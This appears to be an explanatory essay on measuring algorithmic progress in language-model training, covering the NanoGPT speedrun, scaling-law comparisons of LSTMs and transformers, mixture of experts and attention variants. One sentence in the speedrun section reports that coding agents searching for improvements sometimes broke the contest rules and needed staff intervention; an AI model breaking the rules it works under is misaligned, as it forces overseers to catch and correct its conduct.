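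Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison of optimisers by Schmidt and colleagues, which had already found that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

One way to get a well-tuned baseline is to let competitors tune it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, anyone can compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The starting point was Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page from February 2025, entrants may not change the stream of training or validation tokens or use certain slow compiler settings. They must also submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. They can change nearly everything else, so a new entry has to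 beat a recipe that many people have already tried to speed up.

The contest rejected a 2.77-minute run, which would have been a record, under its rule on tokens. The entrant had used a better tokenizer with a vocabulary nearly half the size. The model learned no more from each piece of text, but it needed less computation because it had fewer possible tokens to score.

The list of records reads like a series of ablations in reverse:

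| Change | Time before (minutes) | Time after (minutes) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and rotary positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Muon optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| Newer version of PyTorch, the software library | 13.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| Attention over up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024 | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43 |
| Tighter cap on the model's raw output scores | 3.57 | 3.4 | 1.05 |

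The first record combines rotary positions with better tuning, so we can't tell from it how much rotary positions contributed. Muon came after that tuning, and its factor of 1.26 is close to the factor of about 1.3 that Wen and colleagues measured for small models. Part of the gain from longer attention may come from an easier test, because the rules let entrants evaluate the model on passages of any length, and models predict better with more context.

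By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a plateau until July 2025 and then a fall to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Wang (2026) reported a record of 77 seconds in a June 2026 post on X, which would be 35 times faster than the starting time.

Gundlach uses these records to estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. He spreads the gain of about 30 times over 2019 to 2026, because the starting model follows the design of GPT-2 and many of the improvements, such as rotary positions, were published during those years. The contest has run only since 2024, and the same gain over two years would be a factor of 5.5 a year. The longer period seems the better choice, but it makes the annual rate an average that includes years before the contest began.

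He also compares the speedrun's rate with the experiments he ran with his colleagues. For 2019 to 2023, those experiments imply a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77×. He suspects that some speedrun improvements don't work on larger models, that entrants have tailored their methods to the benchmark, and that the experiments missed some real innovations. Assuming steady progress could also explain part of the gap, since 6.77× is the average rate compounded over four years.

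Nearly all of the saving in time came from using fewer FLOP. Gundlach estimates that everything else, such as better use of the chips, contributed a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest. He had AI coding tools estimate the FLOP counts, but figures on the project's page roughly support his result. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold, and the number of training tokens had fallen from 10 billion to 0.73 billion, or 13.7-fold. If the computation per token stayed about the same, that leaves a factor of about 1.1 for everything else. This is a net figure, so it can hide larger engineering gains. The PyTorch upgrade alone gave almost as large a speedup, so other changes probably made the chips less busy. The starting program was also already highly optimised, with FlashAttention built in.

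Some of the improvements work only at the model size the entrants tested. Gundlach calls these scale-specific effects, a term he takes from his colleague Zachary Brown, and gives tuning tricks and particular learning-rate adjustments as examples. According to the project's page, methods that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores, are unlikely to scale. The page also reports that the October 2024 recipe, tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. That run cost $233, while Karpathy's own reproduction cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the same recipe was about 3.6 times faster than the starting point. The two factors use different targets, so the drop is only suggestive, but most of the gain did carry over to a model twelve times larger.

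Automated entrants could make such tricks more common, because the more variants someone tries against one fixed target, the more likely the winner suits only that target. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let coding agents based on Codex and Claude search for speedrun improvements. Its staff intervened about 100 times, sometimes because the agents had broken the rules.

### What one matched comparison supports

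Careful experiments can rank the same optimisers differently when other parts of the training recipe differ. Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above MARS, but Semenov and colleagues, who compared many of the same optimisers at about the same time, ranked MARS higher. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and MARS is designed to reduce that noise. If this explanation is right, both rankings are correct for the batch sizes used.

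The multiplier measured for a single component, such as rotary position encoding, can vary between studies and between model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44 for rotary encoding and cite an earlier study by Biderman and colleagues that found between 1.1 and 1.3. Sanderson and colleagues measured 1.87 and 1.35 at two model sizes, using the same code and data. The older encoding used for comparison also differed, since GPT-2 learns its position markers instead of using fixed sine waves. Gundlach and colleagues also expect the gain to depend on passage length, and they used passages of only 128 tokens.

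Their result therefore supports only the claim that rotary positions cut the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by about 30% in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on short passages of web text with an otherwise modern recipe.

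## Measuring across scales: gains that stay constant and gains that grow

Experimenters test whether a gain holds at other scales by training both designs at many levels of compute, fitting a scaling law to each and comparing the two lines on logarithmic axes. The gain is constant if the lines are parallel and grows with compute if they spread apart.

### From two curves to a gain

Suppose the old design follows L = E + A_old·C^(−α_old) and the new one follows L = E + A_new·C^(−α_new). They reach the same loss when their reducible losses are equal:

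A_old·C_old^(−α_old) = A_new·C_new^(−α_new)

If both exponents equal α, this rearranges to

C_old / C_new = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

Compute no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the gain is scale-invariant, meaning the same at every level of compute. With α = 0.1, for example, a new design that removes 10% of the reducible loss at every scale has a gain of (1/0.9)^10, or about 2.9.

If the exponents differ, the gain is scale-dependent, and there are two ways to write it. For an old design that uses compute C, it is the CEG function:

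f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

For a new design that uses compute C, it is

g(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) · C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

The two functions differ because they compare the designs at different losses. f(C) is how many times less compute the new design needs to reach the loss that the old design reaches with compute C. g(C) is how many times more compute than C the old design would need to reach the loss that the new design reaches with C. That loss is lower, and the lines are further apart there. When the exponents are equal, f and g are the same constant.

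If the new design has the smaller exponent, its gain shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1. The optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested may be an example, since the best advantage over AdamW fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 as models grew. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, cites another possible case, in which filtering the training text helps small runs, but with enough compute it is better not to filter.

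These formulas assume that both designs have the same E. The usual justification is that irreducible loss depends only on the text, not on the model. But if the old design levels off at a higher loss, its line bends, and over a short range the bend could be mistaken for a smaller exponent. The formulas would then give a large but finite gain even at losses the old design can never reach.

### The LSTM and the transformer

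Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, a 2017-style transformer and an LSTM in this way. The 2017-style transformer used the older activation, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. They trained all three on C4, a large collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million.

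The researchers trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual number, so that every run would reach its most efficient point. For each design, they took the lowest loss any model reached at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats and fitted a line.

| Design | Reducible loss | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2·C^(−0.093) | 0.999 |
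| 2017-style transformer | 74.9·C^(−0.089) | 0.998 |
| LSTM | 39.7·C^(−0.067) | 0.980 |

The lines for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. A transformer trained with SGD also scaled at nearly the same rate as one trained with AdamW, although its training was less stable. But even a small difference in exponents matters over a long range. According to the rounded fits, the modern transformer's gain over the 2017-style one is about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 2 at 10²² FLOP. The fits aren't precise enough to tell whether that growth is real.

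The LSTM's line is clearly flatter, which is why its disadvantage grew from 7.9× to 29× between the two loss thresholds compared earlier. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives a disadvantage of about 77×. That is close to other estimates of the same transition. Ho and colleagues put it at 60×, and Sanderson and colleagues at 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

By 2023, the answer depends heavily on whose compute stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the typical budget of a notable model that year. The rounded fits give:

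| Fixed at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Loss reached | Compute the other design needs | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LSTM | 3.21 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 365× |
| The modern transformer | 2.66 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,600× |

Both gains follow from the same two lines. The first matters to someone who wants to reproduce a very large LSTM cheaply, and the second to someone asking what it would have taken to build a 2023 model without transformers.

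Nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near these sizes. The largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the formula 6·N·D. Estimating the first gain requires extending the LSTM's trend line to about 100,000 times that compute, and estimating the second requires extending it to several hundred million times that compute.

The measurements also can't establish that the line stays straight. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the irreducible loss separately for each design, allowing values from 1.3 to 2.2, all three came out close to 1.9. This is only weak evidence for a common floor, because the LSTM's fitted loss was still about 4.8 at 10¹⁷ FLOP. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP, a curve with a floor of 2.7 and an exponent of 0.090 stays within about 0.003 nats of the published LSTM curve. An LSTM on that curve would improve almost as quickly as a transformer at first but would never get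 below 2.7. The transformer reaches 2.66 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the LSTM couldn't match with any amount of compute, so the gain at that point would be undefined rather than 3,600×. The floor of 2.7 is only an illustration, but it shows that nearly identical measurements can support either conclusion.

The choice of LSTM design could also affect the slope. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer at every size, while their transformers grew deeper as they grew wider. They checked that one layer beat two in their size range, but *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) found that LSTMs for speech recognition worked best with one layer for every 256 units of width. The widest LSTM in the text experiment had 384 units. If the same ratio holds for text, a much larger LSTM should have many layers, and the line extrapolated from single-layer models does not describe the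 best LSTM design at that size.

The sequence length might instead favour the LSTM. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs fell behind transformers mainly late in a passage, so sequences of 128 tokens leave out much of the text where the transformer's advantage should be largest. But the LSTM's training method passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limited what it could learn even within those sequences. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

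### Do other experiments find different exponents?

Earlier evidence was mixed. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) finds that, in several fields, better architectures and optimisers lower the whole learning curve without making it steeper. If that were always true, every gain would be scale-invariant. But those curves relate error to the amount of training data, while the LSTM experiment relates loss to compute. A design could use compute more efficiently as it grows without learning faster from each additional example. Gundlach and colleagues also cite work on translation by Bansal and colleagues, which found that exponents changed little across architectures.

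Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of sound in 23,000 hours of speech, and found that loss fell faster with compute for the transformers. Reducible loss fell as C^(−0.167) for the LSTMs and C^(−0.197) for the transformers, where C is compute, and the irreducible loss was 0.306 for both. Halving the reducible loss therefore took about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a transformer.

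The gap is smaller in speech than in text. For a fixed LSTM budget, ten times the compute raises the transformer's gain by a factor of 1.4 in speech and 1.9 in Gundlach and colleagues' text experiment. Droppo and Elibol used one learning-rate schedule for every model, so some of the difference in slope may arise because that schedule suited one design better as it grew.

At small sizes, their LSTMs were better than their transformers. Anyone who compared the two only at that scale would have measured a gain below 1 and might have abandoned the transformer. Forethought argues that at large scales, even a badly implemented transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM, because losing a factor of ten to poor implementation would still leave a gain of about 100. Tuning errors can hide a growing gain at small scales, but they matter less as the gain grows.

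Results from xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, suggest that recurrent networks don't have to scale badly. xLSTM keeps a fixed-size state but, unlike the original LSTM, can train on all positions of a text in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a Llama-style transformer in 672 training runs. The models ranged from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, far more than in the older LSTM experiment. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every level of compute.

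xLSTM's advantage doesn't seem to grow with compute, however. At 22 tokens per parameter, the fitted exponent was 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. The transformer's exponent was also slightly larger at each of the four higher ratios at which Beck and colleagues fitted both designs. Taken literally, the exponents at 22 tokens per parameter mean that xLSTM's gain shrinks by about 14% for every tenfold increase in compute, though differences this small could easily come from the fit.

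These exponents aren't comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' 0.093, because Beck and colleagues fitted L = λ·C^(−η), with no irreducible loss. If the true curve has a floor E, the apparent exponent at a loss L is

η = α·(L − E)/L

With α = 0.093 and E = 1.9, this gives 0.047 at a loss of 3.8, and less at lower losses. Two transformers may therefore scale the same way even if the exponent given for one is 0.050 and for the other 0.093.

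There are other reasons for caution. Both designs used a training recipe that Beck and colleagues took from an earlier xLSTM model, and some of these researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The texts were 8,192 tokens long, and attention takes a lot of compute at that length. Compute-optimal models of the two designs performed about equally well at equal size, so xLSTM's advantage comes largely from using less compute to relate tokens to one another and more for a bigger model. The main result still counts against treating the older LSTM's exponent as a limit on all recurrent networks.

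### A gain from splitting the budget differently

A gain can also grow when the design stays the same. One example is Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the split between parameters and data that Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. To calculate how much the correction is worth, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' law was true and worked out the loss of a developer who followed the earlier advice:

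L = 1.69 + 28,738/C^0.248 + 20.3/C^0.076

As before, the second term covers parameters and the third covers data. With the best split, the whole reducible loss falls as a single power, C^(−0.154). The gain is the compute C divided by what the best split would need to reach the same loss:

| Compute of the developer who follows Kaplan and colleagues | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5 |
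| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18 |

At 10¹⁷ FLOP, the earlier formula gives a model that is too small. At 10¹⁹ it recommends about 23 tokens per parameter, which is nearly ideal, so a test at that budget would have shown nothing to correct. At larger budgets it recommends too little data, and the penalty grows steadily with compute. The exponents for parameters and data in the underlying law stay constant, but the gain from correcting the formula isn't a simple power of compute over this range. It approaches a power law, roughly C^0.5, only at much larger budgets, where almost all the excess loss comes from the data term.

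The 3.7 figure measures the gain from correcting a formula, which may differ from what developers actually gained. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipe many models followed. Gopher, for example, used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train 280 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. For that budget, the earlier formula recommends about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, and the correction would be worth about 13×. Applied to Gopher's real size and data, the same law gives a gain of about 4×, because its developers had already chosen a smaller model and more data than the formula recommends.

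### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of 2×, relying on published comparisons instead of running their own tests. Two larger studies of these models found bigger gains that grew with compute.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They measured "efficiency leverage", the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture-of-experts model over a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token. They fitted separate rules for the two types of model to set the learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data. They then varied the share of experts in use and the size of each expert. The gain grew with compute in every configuration they tested and was larger when each token used a smaller share of the experts.

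For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts on each token, their fitted formula gives a gain of about 5× at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the top of the range in their main experiments, and just over 7× at 10²² FLOP. The gain grows by about 26% for every tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

A test of the prediction compared two larger models, both trained on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters and used 0.85 billion of them on each token. The dense model used all 6.1 billion of its parameters on each token, so its training took about seven times the compute. The final losses differed by about 0.01 nats. The mixture-of-experts model averaged slightly higher across a large set of benchmarks, 45.5 against 44.0, but scored much lower on one of them, a set of difficult reasoning tasks called BBH, with 35.7 against 48.0.

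*Towards Greater Leverage* is inconsistent about which model had the lower loss. At this scale, a loss difference of 0.01 nats corresponds to roughly 15 to 20% of the compute, so the gain could be closer to 6× or 8×, but the overall conclusion would be the same. The more efficient model also has nearly three times as many parameters to store.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) predicts much larger gains of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP and more than 40× beyond 10²⁵. The paper fits its scaling law to over 100 runs with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. The models' expert layers held 64 times as many parameters as they used on any one token, so even the largest model used fewer than 100 million parameters per token. The runs used at most 130 billion training tokens, so by the short formula none could have used much more than 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The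 40× figure therefore relies on extrapolating the curves to at least 100,000 times as much compute.

Their fitted irreducible loss of 0.47 nats is another reason for doubt. The other fits for web text that Gundlach and colleagues list give values from 1.68 to 2.01. The datasets and tokenizers differ, but such a low value suggests that the fit does not describe very large models well.

Both studies find that the gain grows with compute, but at 10²⁰ FLOP, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain between 4× and 5×, about a quarter of what Krajewski and colleagues predict. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the other study using a smaller share of experts per token, which raises the gain, and partly to it using the same training settings at every scale.

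Both also support Hoffmann and colleagues' caution about the shrinking benefit that Clark and colleagues found, since every model in that study was trained on 130 billion tokens. According to Tian and colleagues' fits, the best mixture-of-experts model at 10²² FLOP trains on about 1.8 times as many tokens as the best dense model. With a fixed amount of data, larger mixture-of-experts models fell further short of what they could have achieved with more, so a real gain appeared to fade.

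The growth may not continue in every configuration. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines when adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged.

### The total at 2023 compute

Gundlach and colleagues combine their estimates into a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. It has three parts:

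| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a 2017-style transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' split | 352× |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7× |
| Changes treated as scale-invariant, including 2× for mixture of experts | 2.6× |

Because the parts multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The first two parts, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the logarithm of the total. Gundlach and colleagues had put the total at 6,930× in the November 2025 version of the paper.

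The earlier worked example gave 3,600× for the modern transformer over the LSTM, which is close to 3,360× only by coincidence. The example leaves out mixture of experts and lets the difference between the two transformers grow with scale. Its result is also sensitive to rounding, since an LSTM exponent of 0.0666, which rounds to 0.067, would raise it to about 5,100×.

For the step from the LSTM to a well-split 2017-style transformer, the rounded fits give about 230× if the LSTM's compute is fixed and about 1,400× if the transformer's is. The first two parts of the total multiply to about 1,300×, which is close to the second figure, so the total seems to be the larger of the two possible answers, the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 model.

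The 2× for mixture of experts is probably too low for recent models. Forethought argues that treating this gain as constant understates how much progress has depended on scale. Replacing the 2× with Tian and colleagues' 7× would raise the total to about 11,800×, and scale-dependent changes would account for 97% of its logarithm. But Gundlach and colleagues estimated progress only up to 2023, and they consider newer ways of scaling the number of experts to be outside that period.

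The difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents matters more. Gundlach and colleagues changed it by 25% in each direction and recalculated the total in two ways:

| What stays fixed as the slope changes | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| The measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485× | 35,860× |
| The coefficient A | 17× | 2.16 million× |

The second range is so wide because the coefficient A is the reducible loss at 1 FLOP, so holding it fixed pivots the line around a point sixteen orders of magnitude below the data. Using the rounded fits and changing only the LSTM's exponent, to about 0.0605 or 0.0735, gives totals close to all four in the table. With A fixed, the steeper line predicts a loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP about 0.7 nats below the measured one, and the flatter line about 0.9 nats above it. The measured losses rule out both lines, so the first range is the one to use.

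Even that range covers a factor of 74. The fit's statistical error is at most 0.001 in any exponent, much smaller than the 25% change, which is about 0.0065. But that error doesn't include the effects of tuning or the choice of data. Gundlach and colleagues cite transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.106 in a study by Porian and colleagues, a spread of 0.014. They also cite an exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different tokenizer. Throughout both ranges in the table, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total.

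## Measuring attention variants, where context length changes the answer

The compute-equivalent gain from a change to attention can vary with context length, even if the model stays the same size. Comparisons between tokens take up a larger share of training compute on longer texts, so the same variant can save 3% of that compute on short texts and more than a quarter on long ones. Other variants save almost no training compute at any length, but developers use them because they save memory when a model generates text.

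### How the variants work

A transformer layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. When the model generates text, it compares every new token with all the earlier ones. The program stores the earlier keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. Longer texts therefore require more computation and more memory.

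To save memory, multi-query attention keeps a single set of keys and values per layer, and grouped-query attention keeps one set for each group of heads. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026), dividing h heads into g groups shrinks the key-value cache by a factor of h/g, but the number of operations still grows with the square of the context length. Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced, stores one short vector per token and computes every head's keys and values from it. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, multi-query attention made long contexts practical in 2019 but gave worse results than the original design, and the two later variants recovered most of that loss.

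Sparse attention saves operations. Its simplest form is a sliding window, which covers only the last few thousand tokens. MoBA (Mixture of Block Attention) divides the earlier text into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and reads only the blocks whose average best matches the query. DSA (DeepSeek Sparse Attention) uses a small network to score every earlier token with little compute, then runs full attention on the highest-scoring ones. MoBA and DSA both have to keep the whole cache, because a later token might attend to any part of it.

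Linear attention saves both operations and memory. Standard attention weights each value v_i by exp(q·k_i), where q is the current query and k_i an earlier key. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k_i), where φ is a simple function. The sum over earlier tokens can then be regrouped:

Σ (φ(q)·φ(k_i)) v_i = φ(q)·S, where S = Σ φ(k_i) v_iᵀ

S is a table of fixed size, and each new token adds one term to it. The model never goes back to individual earlier tokens, so the computation per token and the memory stay constant as the text gets longer. Gated recurrence also scales down the values in S slightly before each addition, much as an LSTM's forget gate does.

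A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so many designers build hybrid models, which keep full attention in some layers. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (Chu, Pai and Ma, 2026) gives the example of Kimi Linear, a 2025 design from Moonshot AI's Kimi team that combines full-attention and linear-attention layers.

| Variant | Attention work for n tokens | KV cache |
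|---|---|---|
| Standard multi-head | grows as n² | full |
| Multi-query, grouped-query, latent | grows as n² | smaller by a constant factor |
| Sliding window | grows as n | stops growing at the window's length |
| MoBA, DSA | a cheap selection step grows as n², the rest as n | full |
| Linear attention, gated recurrence | grows as n | replaced by a fixed-size state |

### How much training compute attention can save

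The model's width d and the context length n determine the largest possible saving. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, with 4d² in the query, key, value and output projections of attention and 8d² in the feed-forward block. At two operations per parameter, the forward pass through these parameters takes about 24d² operations per token.

Comparing a token with one earlier token takes 2d operations across all heads, and adding the weighted value takes another 2d. On average, a token in a text of n tokens has n/2 tokens before it, so attention work comes to 2nd operations per token. The ratio of attention work to parameter work is

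r = 2nd / 24d² = n / (12d)

The backward pass adds to both kinds of work in the same proportion, so the ratio also holds for training as a whole. If a variant keeps a fraction ρ of the attention work and reaches the same loss on the same number of tokens, its compute-equivalent gain is

(1 + r) / (1 + ρ·r)

The gain can't exceed 1 + r, which is what a model would gain if attention work cost nothing. For a width of 4,096:

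| Context length | Ratio r | Gain if attention work were free | Gain if one layer in four keeps full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 32,768 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| 131,072 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 22 | 3.5 |

The last column treats the attention work in the other three layers as negligible, which is roughly right for linear attention on long texts.

This limit is a quick test of any claimed saving. For example, Sanderson and colleagues' estimate of 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention could not have held for the smallest standard GPT-2. That model represents each token with 768 numbers and reads 1,024 tokens, so its gain would have been only 1.11 even if attention took no compute.

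Experiments on small models also overstate how much large models would gain from reducing attention compute. Chu and colleagues use a feed-forward block with three matrices instead of two, which changes the ratio to n/(16d). At 4,096 tokens, the ratio is 0.53 for their narrowest model (width 480) and 0.20 for their widest (width 1,280). If attention took no compute, the gain would therefore be 1.53× in the first and 1.20× in the second. In a model of the same kind with a width of 4,096, it would be only 1.06×. An experimenter can predict, without fitting a scaling law, that the gain shrinks as models get wider at a fixed context length. Lengthening the context as models scale up counteracts this decline.

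### Memory that a training multiplier misses

The size of the KV cache is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Take a model with 60 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, which stores each number in two bytes and has 128,000 tokens of text to remember:

| Design | Stored per token | Total for 128,000 tokens |
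|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head, 64 sets of keys and values | 1.97 MB | 252 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 sets | 246 KB | 31 GB |
| Latent attention with a vector of 512 numbers | 61 KB | 7.9 GB |
| Multi-query, 1 set | 31 KB | 3.9 GB |
| Linear attention, a 128 × 128 table per head | nothing | 0.13 GB at any length |

Eight H100 chips have 640 GB of memory in total. If we ignore the space the model's parameters take up, they could hold two conversations of this length with full multi-head attention, 20 with eight sets of keys and values, and 162 with one set. A smaller cache also speeds up generation, because the chips must reread the cache for every new token.

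A training-compute multiplier captures almost none of this. In training, the model processes all positions of a text together, and the heads do the same number of comparisons whether or not they share keys. Sharing removes a small number of parameters from the key and value matrices, but the loss usually rises slightly. By this measure, multi-query attention looked like a step backwards in Sanderson and colleagues' tests.

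In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes puts these variants in a separate category, "unlockers of long context windows". He wonders whether Amodei's high estimate credits them with a multiplier above 100, but doubts that figure would be right. A forecaster who multiplied a 64-fold saving in memory into effective compute would wrongly treat it as a 64-fold saving in training compute.

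The memory saving is better reported separately, as bytes of cache per token, the number of texts of a stated length that fit on stated hardware, and the generation speed at that length. The change in loss at equal training compute belongs beside these figures, since it measures how much model quality is given up for the saving.

### Cheaper tokens and better learning

An attention variant can reduce training compute by requiring less compute per token or by helping the model learn more from each token. Chu and colleagues derive a multiplier that separates these two effects for their own design, NESTOR.

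NESTOR extends the idea behind mixture of experts to attention. A router sends each token to some of eight "columns", each with its own attention and its own experts, and the model compares the token only with earlier tokens in the same columns. For the derivation, Chu and colleagues reduce this to one linear layer with C columns, in which each token uses a single column. With plenty of data, an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer then needs this many times as much compute to reach the same error:

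(m_old / m_new) × (n₀ + n − 1) / (n₀ + (n − 1)/C)

Here m is the number of independent quantities each design has to estimate from the data, and n₀ is the context length at which attention work equals all other work. In the standard transformer above, n₀ would be 12d. The first factor measures learning and lies between 2 and C, depending on the sizes of the model's parts. The second measures compute and is essentially the earlier formula with ρ = 1/C. It grows from 1 on very short texts towards C on very long ones.

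The first factor depends on an assumption that favours NESTOR. In the simplified data, a hidden label determines which earlier tokens matter and how to combine them, and both designs receive that label. The derivation shows how a gain could arise, but real text may have much less of this structure.

The measured gains are much smaller. Chu and colleagues trained models with about 100 million to 1 billion active parameters on texts of 4,096 tokens, using up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. According to their fitted curves, a mixture-of-experts transformer would need 1.13 to 1.29 times as much compute to match NESTOR, and a dense transformer 3.1 to 4.1 times as much. At this length, NESTOR uses only 1 to 2% fewer FLOP per token than either, so nearly all of the gain comes from better learning. The fitted exponents for NESTOR and the mixture-of-experts model agree to three digits, which suggests that its gain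 over that model stays roughly constant with scale.

The lowest multiplier, 1.13, comes from a loss difference of 0.016 nats at 200 million active parameters. Another pair of runs with a different seed gave a difference of 0.025 nats, which would correspond to a multiplier of about 1.2. Changing the seed therefore moves the multiplier by about half the full range of 1.13 to 1.29.

Neither half of the design clearly improved the loss when tested separately at that size. Column-routed attention with the baseline's experts had a loss between 3.097 and 3.124, compared with 3.108 and 3.113 for the baseline. NESTOR's experts without the columns had losses of 3.113 and 3.116. Only the full design was clearly better, at 3.088 and 3.092, so the attention change alone doesn't explain the gain.

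To test longer texts, Chu and colleagues trained the finished models on another half a billion tokens from long documents. With equal numbers of training tokens, the largest NESTOR model's lead over the mixture-of-experts model hardly changed, from 0.021 nats at a context length of 4,096 tokens to 0.025 at about 64,000. But at the longer length NESTOR needed 18% fewer FLOP per token, and when the researchers used the saved compute to train it on more new text, its lead grew to 0.058 nats. This fits the formula, with the learning factor staying about the same and the cost factor rising with context length.

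The choice of baseline weakens the case for NESTOR. The main comparison uses full attention in every layer of the older designs, while many current models already use sliding windows in most layers. Chu and colleagues also trained mixture-of-experts models with sliding windows, and at some scales these did about as well as NESTOR for similar compute. The sliding-window models fell further behind as size increased, but each was trained with only one seed. A developer who already uses sliding windows should expect a smaller gain than the published 1.13 to 1.29.

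### Sparse attention at 14 billion parameters

Two sets of scaling runs from September 2026 tested larger models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The same team designed both variants and ran both tests, training first on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of about 32,000.

*CoWindow Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first variant, in which every head reads the most recent tokens and the first few tokens of the text. The rest is split by distance between groups of heads, so that each group reads a different stretch and together they cover everything. *MassAlloc Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second variant, which computes the match between every pair of tokens but skips the remaining work for any block in which every weight would be below the average weight. Because it still scores every pair, it can't save as much computation as the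 first.

Both papers use the same full-attention model as their baseline. At 14 billion parameters they report:

| Measure | Full attention | CoWindow | MassAlloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP saved at 4,096 tokens | 0 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Training FLOP saved at 32,000 tokens | 0 | 28.5% | 23.1% |
| Compute-equivalent gain at 32,000 tokens | 1 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Average score on reasoning tests | 64.5 | 64.9 | 64.7 |
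| RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, at 32,000 tokens | 89.4 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

The gain formula closely reproduces the CoWindow savings. A model with 14 billion parameters is typically about 5,120 numbers wide, which makes r about 0.07 at the shorter length and 0.53 at the longer one. The paper's token budgets are consistent with eight groups of heads sharing 1,024 tokens, which would leave about 51% of the attention work at the shorter length and 18% at the longer one. The formula then predicts savings of 3.1% and 28.6%. Anyone could have calculated these savings before training, but the experiment was needed to find out whether the loss would rise.

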